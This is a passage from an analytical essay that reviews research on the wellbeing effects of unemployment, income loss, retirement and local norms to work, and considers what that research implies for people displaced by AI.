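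The ratio differs in other data. In the later German analysis from the *Unemployment* chapter, resigning hurt 75% as much as a company closure. In a study in the World Database of Happiness, the falls were 0.4 after resignations, 0.7 after dismissals and 0.9 after plant closures, so resigning hurt 44% as much as a closure. Lawes and colleagues also found that life satisfaction fell more among Germans who registered as jobseekers because of closures or mass layoffs than among those who registered for other reasons. People who resign seem to suffer less, but resigning from a job is different from wanting to stop work.

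Said also cites a 1994 study in which unemployment raised the rate of poor wellbeing by 77% among people with little education and by 100% among the highly educated. He argues that if money were the main problem, the less educated should suffer more, since they have smaller savings. That is some evidence against the income explanation, but it could also support the optimists' view, because highly educated people probably know fewer unemployed people and so may feel more out of place when they lose a job.

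Retirees are a better test of Said's claim, because most of them did want to stop. Chan and colleagues describe a study that followed people through retirement. The wellbeing of about 70% hardly changed, about 25% got worse and then recovered, and about 5% improved steadily. No group declined permanently, although the study covered only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring. Most retirees also seem to keep their sense of purpose. The average fall in purpose is small, and people who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often feel more purposeful.

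But 20% to 30% of retirees feel that they had no choice, usually because of poor health, a lost job or the need to care for someone. They suffer declines more like those of the unemployed, and they remain worse off than voluntary retirees even after researchers account for health and income. This is evidence against the view that stigma causes most of the harm, since few people look down on a 66-year-old for not working, whether or not she chose to stop. Chan and colleagues conclude that choice matters more than whether someone works. They cite a similar finding that mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worse than any others, including those who had a job but wanted to be at home.

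AI displacement would be involuntary. But if the harm comes from the mismatch between what people want and what they get, displacement on full pay might do little harm to the three quarters of Jacobs' workers who would have accepted that deal anyway. It would mostly hurt those who wanted to keep working, who are still a lot of people, and some of the others would find that they had misjudged how they would feel about stopping.

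Voluntary retirees also have advantages that a displaced 30-year-old would lack. They have finished a career, and most people think retirees have earned their rest. Many also replace some of what their job gave them, for example by volunteering. In studies, older adults who volunteer even an hour a week tend to have better wellbeing, though healthy and cheerful people are presumably also more likely to volunteer.

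Lottery winners look like better evidence for Jahoda. In several American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of them kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which is far too little for most people to retire on. In one American study, though, the average was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. If about 85% to 89% of those Americans kept working, the ones who quit had won around $20 million on average. So winners of bigger prizes seem more likely to quit, but many people keep working after winning several million dollars.

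Many Swedish lottery winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours, so they wanted more free time without giving up their jobs. Their choices show that people who can afford to stop working still value it, but not that the winners would have been unhappy without it. Like Jacobs' respondents, they were also deciding whether to stop working while most other people continued.

### Income, control and prospects

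Fryer thought Jahoda had the cause wrong. He argued that unemployed people could organise their own days and find their own purposes if they had the money, and that their days lack structure because they don't. Someone who doesn't know how they will pay next month's rent can't sign up for a course, plan a trip or move to another city. In Fryer's account, this loss of *agency*, the ability to plan and act on one's plans, causes their distress.

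The best evidence for Fryer's view comes from a study by Jianbo Luo, as described by the psychology news site PsyPost. Luo used data on 76,000 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, the same survey the Winkelmanns used. Unemployment was not associated with lower wellbeing among people whose household income was still well above what they needed to maintain their standard of living, or among those who were as satisfied with their finances as before. Luo concludes that income is the main benefit of having a job. In other work, he argues that people don't get used to unemployment because they still can't afford their old way of life.

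This differs greatly from the Winkelmanns' estimate that lost income accounts for less than a tenth of the damage. The estimates may differ partly because the Winkelmanns measured current household income, while Luo asked whether the money was enough. A couple with savings and low rent may barely notice losing a third of their income, while a couple without them may face eviction.

But Luo's approach has a serious weakness. Satisfaction with one's finances is itself a feeling, and unemployed people who are coping well will tend to feel better about their money too. Selecting people who are satisfied with their finances therefore partly selects people who are coping well. Those with ample household income are also unusual, since many probably have a partner with a good salary. Luo's results show that plenty of people can be unemployed without becoming unhappy, but they don't show that the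 rest would have been happy if they had been given money.

Research on safety nets avoids some of these problems. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Wealth protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe, as one would expect if European benefits already provided that protection. Americans and Europeans differ in many other ways, but within the United States, too, job loss harms health less and raises the risk of suicide less where unemployment benefits are more generous.

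Mass displacement would also worsen people's job prospects. The *prospect effect* is the hypothesis that high unemployment hurts unemployed people more because it lowers their chance of finding a job. It counteracts any relief from sharing the experience with others, and regional estimates reflect the net effect of the two.

People displaced by AI would face the prospect of never working again. Suppose an unemployed woman loses 1.2 points of life satisfaction for as long as she is out of work, and finds a job after two years. Her total loss is 2.4 point-years. Now suppose she loses her job to AI with 30 years of her career left, and her loss is 60% smaller, or 0.48 points, because many others are also out of work. Over 30 years, her total loss is 14.4 point-years, six times as much. For the total to stay at 2.4, her loss at any given time would have to fall to 0.08 points. Each displaced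 person could therefore suffer far more over a lifetime, even if being out of work hurt less at any given moment.

Permanence might help in some ways, though. Someone who knows there are no jobs can stop applying and waiting for rejections, and can plan for a life without one. Poor job prospects should also matter much less to someone whose income doesn't depend on finding a job.

### Who would control the money

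If AI did most of the work, that income would have to come from the state or the owners of AI, and people would depend on them without being able to threaten to withhold their labour. Today, workers can strike, quit or move to another employer, and governments need their taxes. Jacobin's *Work, Well-Being, and the Prospect of Job Extinction* warns that if AI eliminates work, workers could also lose the power they would need to resist that outcome.

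Chan and colleagues look for evidence in marriages and in the Gulf states. Women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones, which suggests that some dependent wives stay because they can't afford to go. Men who depend entirely on their partners' earnings are more distressed than those who earn about half of the couple's income. Women's standard of living falls by 45% on average after a divorce past the age of 50, and men's falls by 21%.

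Gulf governments long employed most working citizens in comfortable public-sector jobs, and people in those jobs reported high life satisfaction. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities, and when citizens objected, the authorities often became more repressive. People who depend on a government can evidently be content for a long time before they discover how little say they have.

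Pensioners complicate this argument, because they depend on the state and most are satisfied with their lives. But they usually have a legal right to their pensions, vote in large numbers, and can tell themselves that they paid in. Displaced people would keep their votes, and could feel similarly secure if they owned part of the AI economy outright. Many Americans seem to like that idea. In a poll reported in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, the most popular answer to who should own robots and AI systems was that every citizen should own an equal share.

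In a US survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, only 11% of workers were highly confident that government agencies would be helpful if AI significantly affected their jobs, and 52% of all adults thought AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. This lack of trust could itself hurt wellbeing, because monthly payments relieve anxiety only if people believe they will continue.

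Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* offers 18th-century aristocrats as a hopeful precedent. They fit this view better than they fit Jahoda's. They did not work for pay or see work as a source of meaning, but they had land, connections at court and a role in governing. A displaced worker on a basic income would have similar free time without that power.

### If income were fully replaced

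The two explanations predict very different outcomes if everyone is guaranteed enough money for life, but nearly the same outcomes if someone else could take the money away.

| Situation | If lost routine and purpose do most of the harm | If lost income and control do most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A few people lose their jobs, with full pay guaranteed for life | Most of the harm remains | Little harm remains |
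| Nearly everyone does, with full pay guaranteed for life | Status may recover, but most of the harm remains | Little harm remains |
| Nearly everyone does, with full pay that a government or company could cut at any time | Most of the harm remains, for the same reasons as with guaranteed pay | Much of the harm remains, because people can't safely plan |
| Nearly everyone does, with full pay guaranteed for life and plenty of organised unpaid activity | Little harm remains if the activities feel worthwhile | Little harm remains, with or without the activities |

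Fryer's view also requires "full pay" to mean more than last year's salary. If a 25-year-old loses her job, a fixed income would replace her current wages but not the decades of possible raises or the chance to earn more by working harder.

People who share Jahoda's view have reason to prefer guaranteed jobs to a basic income. Most Americans also prefer guaranteed jobs, according to Ramamurti. Some evidence suggests that such jobs help. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on conservation projects during the Great Depression, lengthened their lives by about a year, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. But those men were doing work that needed doing. If AI could do the work better and everyone knew it, a guaranteed job might still provide routine and company but little sense of making a difference. It would also leave people dependent on the state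 for both their income and something to do.

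## Does unemployment hurt less where more people are unemployed?

Unemployment varies a lot between places and over time, so researchers can test on a small scale whether it hurts less when more people are unemployed. Oesch and Lipps report in *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?* (2013) that rates in German states ranged from 2.3% in Baden-Württemberg in 1991 to 22.4% in Saxony-Anhalt in 2004. If Balwit and Hauskeller are right, losing a job should have hurt less in Saxony-Anhalt. Economists call this the *social-norm effect*, because they assume that the norm to work is weaker where fewer people follow it.

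But jobs were also much harder to find in Saxony-Anhalt, so the prospect effect should have made unemployment worse there.

### The standard test

Most researchers in this field estimate some version of the same equation:

W = a + b₁U + b₂R + b₃(U × R)

*W* is a person's wellbeing, *U* is 1 if they are unemployed and 0 if they have a job, and *R* is the unemployment rate in their area, in percent. In a fixed-effects estimate, *a* is each person's normal level of wellbeing. Researchers usually adjust for factors such as income, age and marital status.

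b₁ is the unemployment penalty in an area where nobody else is unemployed, so it should be negative. b₂ is how much the wellbeing of people with jobs changes when the local unemployment rate rises by one percentage point. b₃ is the change for unemployed people minus the change for people with jobs. If b₃ is positive, the gap between the two groups narrows as unemployment rises, which researchers usually count as a social-norm effect. If it is negative, the gap widens, as the prospect effect predicts.

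A positive b₃ means that the wellbeing gap between workers and the unemployed is narrower where unemployment is higher, but the gap can narrow because workers feel worse, even if the unemployed feel no better. The wellbeing of the unemployed changes by b₂ + b₃ for each extra point of unemployment. Someone displaced by AI would go from having a job when unemployment is low to having none when it is very high, so their loss would depend on b₂ + b₃, not b₃ alone.

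### Unemployed men in Britain

*Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) provides the best-known evidence for the social-norm effect. Clark used seven waves of the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people every year from 1991, and measured wellbeing with the GHQ-12. He tried three definitions of the *reference group*, the people someone compares their own situation with: everyone in the region, the person's partner, and the other members of the household.

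With all three, unemployed people had better mental wellbeing when more of their reference group was unemployed. The relationship was far stronger for men, and it held when Clark compared the same people at different times. In *Unemployment As A Social Norm*, a 2001 working-paper version, Clark also reported that unemployment in the reference group often lowered the wellbeing of people with jobs. So in Britain the wellbeing gap between employed and unemployed people seems to have narrowed both because unemployed people felt better and because employed people felt worse.

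The partner result is interesting because a couple with two unemployed people usually has less money than a couple with one. A partner's joblessness also reveals less about the local job market than the regional unemployment rate does, so the prospect effect should influence this result less. But couples who are out of work together can also spend their days together, which could explain the result without norms. The household result may not hold elsewhere. *Boon or Bane?* (Clark, Knabe and Rätzel, 2008) cites a 2006 Australian study in which unemployed people's wellbeing got worse when other members of their household were unemployed too.

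### One German survey, two conclusions

Clark and colleagues then repeated the regional test using life satisfaction data from the German Socio-Economic Panel for 1984 to 2006, with about 60,000 observations for each sex. For men, b₁ was −1.19, b₂ was −0.017 and b₃ was 0.019. The penalty was therefore about 1.09 points in a state with 5% unemployment and 0.81 in a state with 20%.

Nearly all of this narrowing came from men with jobs, who were less satisfied where unemployment was high. Unemployed men were about equally satisfied everywhere. On these coefficients, a man who lost his job in a state where unemployment stayed at 5% would lose 1.09 points, compared with 1.07 if unemployment rose to 15% at the same time. The narrower gap is a social-norm effect by the usual definition, but his loss would be only 0.02 points smaller. *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany* (2009), a companion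 article by the same economists, concludes that regional unemployment benefits nobody and hurts the employed more than the unemployed.

For women, b₃ was −0.019. Their penalty grew from 0.54 points at 5% unemployment to 0.83 at 20%, about as large as men's at that level. This may be because men feel more pressure to be breadwinners and so gain more when the norm weakens. Attitudes seem to matter. *Gender and unemployment summary report* describes a British survey in which women who believed both partners should earn suffered more from losing a job than men did on average, while women with traditional views suffered less.

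Oesch and Lipps used the same German survey with four more years of data and concluded that unemployment hurts no less where more people are unemployed. Their data included 8,310 moves from employment into unemployment. They averaged the fall in life satisfaction for each state over periods of about five years, and found no relationship with the unemployment rate in the 46 combinations of state and period that had enough data. Between 2000 and 2005, unemployment was below 6% in Bavaria and above 16% in Saxony, but the life satisfaction of people who lost their jobs fell by 10% in both states.

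In their fixed-effects estimates, b₃ was 0.006 for men, too small to distinguish from zero, and −0.017 for women. The two teams' estimates for women are therefore almost identical. Both teams also found that unemployment among others did not make unemployed men happier, but they disagree about whether the happiness gap between unemployed and employed men narrowed.

Part of the disagreement about men may come from differences in who was studied. Oesch and Lipps included only people who had a job when they first joined the survey. This leaves out people who were already unemployed, some of whom had probably been out of work for years and had little hope of finding a job.

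The economist Adrian Chadi also used the German survey and found that unemployment hurt *more* where the regional rate was higher. According to Howley and Knight's *The externality cost of neighbour's at work* (2016), Chadi thinks researchers have to allow for the large differences between East and West Germany, and he objects that the social-norm effect appears only if they leave women out. Clark and colleagues did report women's results, so they did not hide the difference between men and women. Still, a benefit only to men is weak support for the claim that shared joblessness would be easier for everyone.

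Oesch and Lipps found no effect in Switzerland either, but this is very weak evidence that there is none. The Swiss data contained only 330 moves into unemployment, and regional unemployment rates never exceeded 6.7%. For men, b₃ could be anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.24, a range that includes both a very large social-norm effect and a very large prospect effect.

Studies from other countries are just as divided. Hajdu and Hajdu (2020), who review them in *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?*, mention an Australian study that found unemployment hurt less where it was more common, but only for men, and a Turkish study that found the same only for women. A Greek study found that unemployment did more harm when more people were unemployed. In South Africa, Clark and colleagues found that regional unemployment hurt the unemployed much less than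 it hurt the employed, but still hurt them.

### Comparing places and comparing years

Regions with high unemployment differ from other regions in many ways, and these differences can look like a social-norm effect. Suppose unemployment has been 12% for decades in one region, where benefits are generous, and 4% in another, where they are meagre. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction by 0.8 points in the first region and 1.2 in the second, purely because of the benefits. Then a recession adds 5 percentage points to the unemployment rate in both regions, which makes jobs harder to find and increases both losses by 0.1 points. Job loss now hurts more in each region than it did before the recession, but a researcher who pools the two regions will still find that it hurts less where unemployment is higher.

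Hajdu and Hajdu avoid this problem by allowing each region its own typical penalty, then testing whether that penalty changes as the region's unemployment rises or falls. They used European Social Survey data from 2002 to 2017 on 130,264 working-age people in 137 regions of 19 countries.

The results depended on the method. With the ordinary method, b₃ was close to zero for life satisfaction and 0.010 for happiness, a small but statistically significant social-norm effect. When the model allowed the unemployment penalty to vary by region and included a full set of controls, b₃ for life satisfaction was −0.026. Unemployment lowered life satisfaction by about 0.26 points more, or roughly a quarter more, where the regional rate was 10 percentage points higher. The social-norm effect on happiness disappeared. Results from a depression questionnaire also suggested that unemployment hurt more where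 the rate was higher, but the estimate was imprecise.

Life ratings were the measure that got worse, which goes against the optimists' expectation that having other unemployed people around would help mainly with those ratings. The happiness question isn't a good measure of daily mood, though, because it asked how happy people were "taking all things together".

This method removes permanent differences between regions, but it could easily miss a real social-norm effect. In the average region, unemployment varied by only 7 percentage points over the whole period. If the norm to work adjusts slowly, as Lindbeck and colleagues assume, a few bad years would hurt people's job prospects immediately but barely weaken the norm. If a region's norm had weakened over several decades, Hajdu and Hajdu's method would remove that difference along with the other permanent ones.

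There is some evidence that unemployment hurts less where it has been high for a long time. Clark and colleagues cite a 1987 study of England and Wales in which unemployed men had significantly better psychological health in areas with chronically high unemployment. Slowly weakening norms would explain this, but so would other lasting differences between those areas and the rest of the country. Researchers can compare years instead of places, but that may not give norms enough time to change.

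### Neighbours

Germany has only 16 states, and an unemployed person in Munich is unlikely to judge their own life by the employment rate in the rest of Bavaria. In *Staying Down with the Joneses*, Howley and Knight (2021) used much smaller areas, neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents. They matched people in England who took part in a large British household survey between 2009 and 2018 with the proportion of working-age adults in their neighbourhood who were involuntarily out of work.

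The results are the most encouraging for the optimists since Clark's. On a version of the GHQ-12 that runs from 0 to 36, the unemployed scored 1.86 points worse than the employed where 4% of adults were out of work, but only 0.52 points worse where 56% were. Judging by the coefficients, about half of this narrowing came from better wellbeing among the unemployed and the rest from worse wellbeing among people with jobs. The pattern was similar for life satisfaction. In the hardest-hit neighbourhoods, there was little difference between employed and unemployed people over 45.

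Few neighbourhoods have close to 56% of their adults out of work, so that figure depends on fitting a straight line through places with much less joblessness. When joblessness is 10 points higher, a more ordinary difference, the gap shrinks by 0.25, or about 13% of the gap in a neighbourhood with no joblessness.

The gap might also be smaller in these neighbourhoods for other reasons. Howley and Knight had only one joblessness figure for each neighbourhood, published in 2015, so they couldn't test whether losing a job became easier as more neighbours lost theirs. They compared people who became unemployed in different places, so their study has the same problem as the regional studies. They controlled for neighbourhood deprivation but not for job quality. In Australian research that they cite, people in the worst jobs had mental health as bad as that of the unemployed, or worse. If jobs in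 high-unemployment neighbourhoods tend to be insecure and unpleasant, people there lose less when they lose a job. Howley and Knight say they are not trying to estimate a causal effect.

The neighbourhood figure also includes people who can't work because of illness, disability or caring responsibilities. Few people blame someone for being too ill to work, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the norm to work is weak there.

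The evidence on differences between men and women is unclear even within this project. In the 2016 version, which used fewer years of data, Howley and Knight found that neighbourhood joblessness helped unemployed men and women about equally. In the 2021 version, the effect was statistically significant only for men, but the estimate for women was so imprecise that the true effect could easily be as large as for men.

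The 2016 paper also uses a question from two waves of the survey, in which people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they were similar to their neighbours. Each step towards "strongly agree" reduced the gap between the employed and the unemployed by about 0.19 points, and this time the effect appeared only among men. Howley and Knight take this as support for the social-norm effect. But most people's neighbours have jobs, so if comparison is what hurts, an unemployed man who identifies with his neighbours should feel more out of place. The result fits better with the idea that people cope better when they feel they belong, which they might feel whether or not their neighbours have jobs.

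### Separating norms from prospects

If the social-norm and prospect effects are equally strong, they cancel out and b₃ is zero. To separate them, Oesch and Lipps added the unemployment rate in each person's sector of the economy. They reasoned that the regional rate should capture norms, which depend mainly on friends and neighbours, while a builder's chances of finding another job depend more on unemployment in construction. Once the sector rate accounted for prospects, any hidden social-norm effect should have appeared in the regional coefficient.

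The regional b₃ barely changed, staying at −0.017 for women and moving from 0.006 to 0.007 for men. High unemployment in a sector reduced the life satisfaction of everyone in it, but by no more for the unemployed than for people with jobs.

This last result suggests that the sectoral rate is a poor measure of job prospects. If it measured them well, a higher rate should have hurt unemployed people more than employed people, unless prospects matter much less than most researchers think. An unemployed builder can also apply to a local warehouse, so the regional rate still partly reflects his chances. Many of his friends may also be builders, so the sectoral rate may partly measure norms. The test therefore doesn't rule out a social-norm effect that worse job prospects cancel out.

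Asking people about their job prospects may work better. The German survey asks the unemployed whether it would be easy, difficult or almost impossible to find a suitable job. Clark and colleagues found that 45% of those who said "easy" had a job a year later, compared with 23% of the others. Unemployed men with good prospects rated their lives 0.47 points lower where regional unemployment was 10 percentage points higher, but regional unemployment made no significant difference to the ratings of men with poor prospects.

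So the prospect effect may disappear once a man already has little hope of finding a job. That could matter for permanent displacement, but it offers little comfort, because unemployed men with poor prospects rated their lives at 5.33 on average, against 7.49 for men in secure jobs. High unemployment did not make the unemployed men with poor prospects worse off, but having other unemployed people around did not clearly make them better off either. Unemployed women with poor prospects were less satisfied where unemployment was higher. Only about 5% of the unemployed men said that finding a job would be easy, so the comparison with them rests on a small group.

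Hajdu and Hajdu found a similar pattern when they separated unemployed people who were looking for a job from those who wanted one but had stopped looking. Higher unemployment increased the life satisfaction penalty for those still looking (b₃ = −0.031) but had almost no effect on the penalty for those who had stopped. This difference could be due to chance. People displaced by AI would probably come to resemble those who had stopped looking, whose penalty was also large, at roughly 0.8 points.

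### Who is unemployed, and whether the rate measures the norm

The mix of unemployed people also changes with the unemployment rate. When few people are out of work, those who are unemployed are more likely to be in poor health or otherwise hard to employ. In a deep recession, healthy and skilled workers lose their jobs too, so the average unemployed person looks better off even if nobody's experience of unemployment has improved. Hajdu and Hajdu describe a comparison of European countries in which this change in the mix seems to explain most of an apparent social-norm effect on health.

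Fixed-effects estimates remove stable differences in people's wellbeing, but not differences in how badly they react to losing a job. Clark found that people whose wellbeing fell the most when they became unemployed were less likely to stay unemployed. These people may find work quickly when jobs are plentiful but not when jobs are scarce, so they would make up a larger share of the unemployed when unemployment is high. This would make unemployment look more painful when it is widespread and could hide a real social-norm effect.

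A more basic problem is that the unemployment rate may be a poor measure of the norm to work. Hajdu and Hajdu note that some studies have found a stronger norm where unemployment is higher, and that studies measuring the norm directly tend to find more support for the idea that norms matter. A weak relationship between local unemployment and wellbeing would then be evidence against using the unemployment rate to measure the norm, rather than against the optimists' whole theory.

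That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help much with the prediction about AI. Optimists expect the norm to weaken *because* most people are out of work. If unemployment can rise by 10 or 15 points without weakening the norm, then weakening it must take far more joblessness, far more time, or something else that changes people's minds. Even in Saxony-Anhalt in 2004, more than three quarters of the workforce had jobs.

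### People who still have jobs

Researchers disagree much less about people with jobs, who are less satisfied with life where unemployment is higher. In the German data that Clark and colleagues used, employed men were 0.17 points less satisfied where unemployment was 10 percentage points higher. They calculate that this is as bad as losing about €8,600 a year in household income. Oesch and Lipps found a loss of 0.26 to 0.28 points for employed men and women, and Hajdu and Hajdu found a loss of about 0.3 points across Europe.

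These losses are much smaller per person than the unemployment penalty, but far more people suffer them. Suppose unemployment among 100 German men rises from 5% to 15%. Clark and colleagues' coefficients imply that life satisfaction falls by a total of 10.7 points among the 10 men who lose their jobs and by about 14.5 points, more than half of the harm, among the 85 who keep theirs.

Clark and colleagues' estimates suggest that fear of losing their own jobs accounts for only about a sixth of the effect of unemployment on employed men's satisfaction. Each extra percentage point of unemployment reduces the share of employed men who feel secure in their jobs by about 0.75 percentage points, and men who don't feel secure are 0.36 points less satisfied. Multiplying these figures gives an average drop in satisfaction of about 0.003 points. Even men who said they were not at all concerned about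 their job security were less satisfied in states with high unemployment.

The question about job security is crude, so it probably misses some of the fear. High unemployment can hurt workers in other ways too. Clark and colleagues cite research finding that people who kept their jobs through layoffs felt guilty towards coworkers who lost theirs, and that workers stayed in distressing jobs because they couldn't find better ones. But the work itself doesn't seem to become less pleasant. In *Worker Well-Being in Booms and Busts* (2010), Clark found that in bad economic times British workers had worse mental wellbeing and were less satisfied with their pay and job security, but more satisfied with the work they did.

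Not knowing whether you will lose your job may be worse than knowing you will. Clark and colleagues mention a 1995 study in which workers facing layoffs began to feel better once they knew they would lose their jobs. If the same is true of AI displacement, some of the harm to workers would end once they found out whether AI would replace them.

Finland is a partial exception. Its unemployment rate rose from 3% to 17% in the 1990s, but *Elusive Effects of Unemployment on Happiness* reports no fall in average wellbeing. The German estimates imply a fall of roughly 0.3 or 0.4 points at the peak. However, the Finnish study used only three surveys, from 1990, 1996 and 2000, and a lot else changed in Finland over that decade.

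### How much relief is there?

The table shows how wellbeing differs where unemployment is 10 percentage points higher. The first five rows use life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and the last uses the 36-point version of the GHQ-12.

| Study and group | People with jobs | Unemployed people | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, German men | −0.17 | +0.02 | 0.19 smaller |
| Clark and colleagues, German women | −0.08 | −0.27 | 0.19 larger |
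| Oesch and Lipps, German men | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.06 smaller |
| Oesch and Lipps, German women | −0.28 | −0.45 | 0.17 larger |
| Hajdu and Hajdu, 19 European countries | −0.30 | −0.56 | 0.26 larger |
| Howley and Knight, English neighbourhoods | −0.13 | +0.12 | 0.25 smaller |

Several of the smaller figures could be due to chance, including the 0.02 for unemployed German men and the 0.06 in the third row.

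The middle column matters most for AI, and it contains little evidence for optimism. Among these studies, only the English neighbourhood estimates suggest that unemployed people are noticeably better off where more people share their situation. Clark's older British study found a similar pattern for men. Both used the GHQ-12 as their main measure, and both results could reflect other differences between places. In Germany and across Europe, the unemployed were at best no worse off where unemployment was higher, and often clearly worse off.

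There is better evidence that the gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people narrows, but only for men. Even for men, the more favourable estimates imply that 10 extra percentage points of unemployment narrow the gap by about 13% to 16%, and in Germany that was almost entirely because men with jobs were less satisfied. The modest version of the optimists' argument could still be right, since worse job prospects could offset a real benefit from having company. But there is almost no support here for the ambitious version, in which most of the harm not explained by lost income disappears when joblessness is shared. Regional unemployment rates are too low to show whether a much larger benefit could appear once most people were out of work.

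## The norm to work and the people one compares oneself with

Some researchers have measured the norm to work directly instead of relying on the unemployment rate. If optimists such as Balwit and Hauskeller are right, unemployment should hurt more where the norm is stronger, and less once people reach an age when nobody expects them to work. The evidence supports both predictions better than the one about local unemployment.

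### Votes and surveys

In 1997, the Swiss government cut unemployment benefits by 1% for people who had earned little and by 3% for those who had earned more. Unions and a committee of unemployed people forced a national vote on the cut. Because so little money was at stake, much of the argument was about whether the unemployed deserved help. A former senior labour official said at least two thirds of them were addicts or "work shy". Voters narrowly rejected the cut, with 49.2% in favour, but support varied widely, even between neighbouring towns.

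Stutzer and Lalive (2003), in *The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being*, used a community's support for the cut to measure its norm to work. The measure is imperfect, since 29% of the cut's supporters said in an exit poll that their main reason was financial. But cantons with more support for the cut also tended to have more people who agreed with a survey statement that someone who doesn't live off their own income is "useless" (a correlation of 0.55).

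They then looked at the life satisfaction of 1,397 people in 125 communities. Where support for the cut was one standard deviation (about 11 percentage points) higher, the unemployed were 20 percentage points less likely, relative to the employed, to rate their lives at 9 or 10 out of 10. Adjusting for local unemployment reduced this to 17 points, and local unemployment itself made no significant difference.

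In most of the regional studies, the gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people narrowed mainly because people with jobs felt worse. Stutzer and Lalive's coefficients instead imply that about three quarters of the narrowing in places with a weak norm to work came from greater satisfaction among the unemployed. This supports the optimists' case, but the evidence is fragile. The survey ran from 1992 to 1994, several years before the vote, and probably included few unemployed people. Hard times may also weaken a community's norm, and Stutzer and Lalive say they could not rule this out.

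They also followed 76,770 people who became unemployed in the six months after the vote. Where support for the cut was 10 percentage points higher, people found regular jobs about 5% faster than others in the same local labour market. The effect was weaker in larger towns, and much weaker for people who spoke the local language as a second language. This suggests that people were responding partly to pressure from their neighbours, not just to their own work ethic. If that pressure persisted after near-universal displacement, it would push people to look for jobs that didn't exist.

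Comparisons between countries give similar results. Chan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which unemployment did more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work, and a European study in which it did more harm in individualistic countries. Kades cites a 2011 study by Stavrova, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer as further evidence that norms affect how much unemployment harms people psychologically. A weakness of these comparisons is that countries with a strong norm may also pay lower benefits. Winkelmann raises the same problem for studies of benefits, whose results could reflect the effect of norms.

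He also describes a study of 82 countries that partly avoids the problem. The gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people was larger in mainly Protestant countries, as one would expect if Protestants have a stronger work ethic. Within the same country, Protestants also suffered more from unemployment than other people, who presumably lived under the same benefit rules.

In the German panel, Winkelmann compared people who said in 2012 that a successful career was important to them with people who said it wasn't. Unemployment was associated with a larger drop in life satisfaction in the first group, but with a similar drop in how often people felt happy in both groups. This fits the theory that norms affect how people judge their lives more than how they feel day to day. It also suggests that something other than norms makes unemployed people feel happy less often. But the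 survey question is about ambition, and someone who badly wants a career has more to lose from unemployment, whatever other people think.

### Unemployed people who retire

When someone who has been unemployed for years retires, their daily life hardly changes. They already have no job, and their income often stays about the same, but other people stop expecting them to work. Because retirement changes the norm they face and little else, it provides the clearest evidence that the norm matters.

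*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used the German panel to follow people from working life into retirement, and found that life satisfaction rose substantially when unemployed people retired. The 2011 working-paper version, which covers 1984 to 2009, reports that people who retired from a job stayed about as satisfied as before, on average. They had met the social expectations for working-age people and then met those for pensioners, so retiring should not have changed their identity utility.

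The gain for the unemployed was about 0.3 points out of 10, according to a summary by the journalist Catherine Rampell quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). She says this is about twice the boost newlyweds get.

The three economists at first thought people recovered more fully. In VoxEU's *how retiring makes unemployed happier*, they wrote that retirement returned people to their satisfaction before their last spell of unemployment, and concluded that lost identity was the largest part of the long-term psychological harm. But later work on scarring among retirees, which they describe in *Happiness, Work, and Identity*, put the remaining loss at about 0.5 points in the first year of retirement and less after that. If unemployment had lowered people's satisfaction by 0.8 points and retirement raised it by 0.3, no longer being expected to work immediately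 removed a little over a third of the harm. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different analyses, but it fits the modest version of the optimists' argument much better than the ambitious one.

*Why life gets better after age 50, for some* (Van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues, 2022) covers men who did *not* retire. It uses surveys from ten European countries to study how unemployed men's mental health changed when they passed the earliest age at which people like them could usually claim a public pension. This age depends on country and year of birth. For example, an unemployed Austrian man of 61 has passed it, while a Swiss man of 61 has two years to go. Comparing changes in such men's mental health lets researchers separate the effect of reaching early retirement age from the effect of getting older.

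The men counted as unemployed if they worked less than ten hours a week and received neither a pension nor disability benefits. They counted as depressed if they had at least four of twelve symptoms, such as poor sleep, guilt and tearfulness. After they passed early retirement age, the share who were depressed fell by 23 percentage points compared with men who had not reached it. (Chan and colleagues give the figure as 23%, but Tinbergen Institute's *Why Life Gets Better after Age 50, for Some* (2025) confirms that it is in percentage points.) With a broader comparison group, the fall was 15 points.

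The timing fits a change in the norm. Depression among the unemployed men fell by 18 points within about a year of their reaching early retirement age and by 37 points after four or five years, as more men of the same age retired. The unemployed men became more likely to call themselves retired, although they had no pension. Depression did not fall among men with jobs or among disabled men, whom few people had expected to work anyway.

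The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, which is hard to believe. A fall of 37 percentage points is only possible if at least 37% of the men would otherwise have been depressed, but the average over the whole sample was 27%. The average number of symptoms fell much less, by about 0.7 in a group that averaged 2.4, so many men may have dropped just below the threshold for depression. The margin of error is also hard to estimate, because the men fall into only nine groups by early retirement age.

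If these men felt better because the norm to work had weakened, then the norm affected how they felt as well as how they rated their lives. That would be good news for displaced people, but it would also be some evidence against the theory that norms mainly affect life ratings.

### Other reasons they might feel better

Retirement also ends *job applications and rejections*. Relief from these is unlikely to explain the German result, because Hetschko and colleagues point out that the unemployed people in that study had hardly looked for work in the year before they retired. But some of the men in the European study may have stopped looking when they passed early retirement age and felt better as a result.

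Rampell, quoted by Marginal Revolution, suggests that hope keeps people unhappy while they are unemployed. If so, near-universal AI displacement might hurt less because people would have no hope of finding another job. But losing hope can't be enough by itself, since unemployed people with little hope of finding a job still had a large wellbeing penalty in the regional studies.

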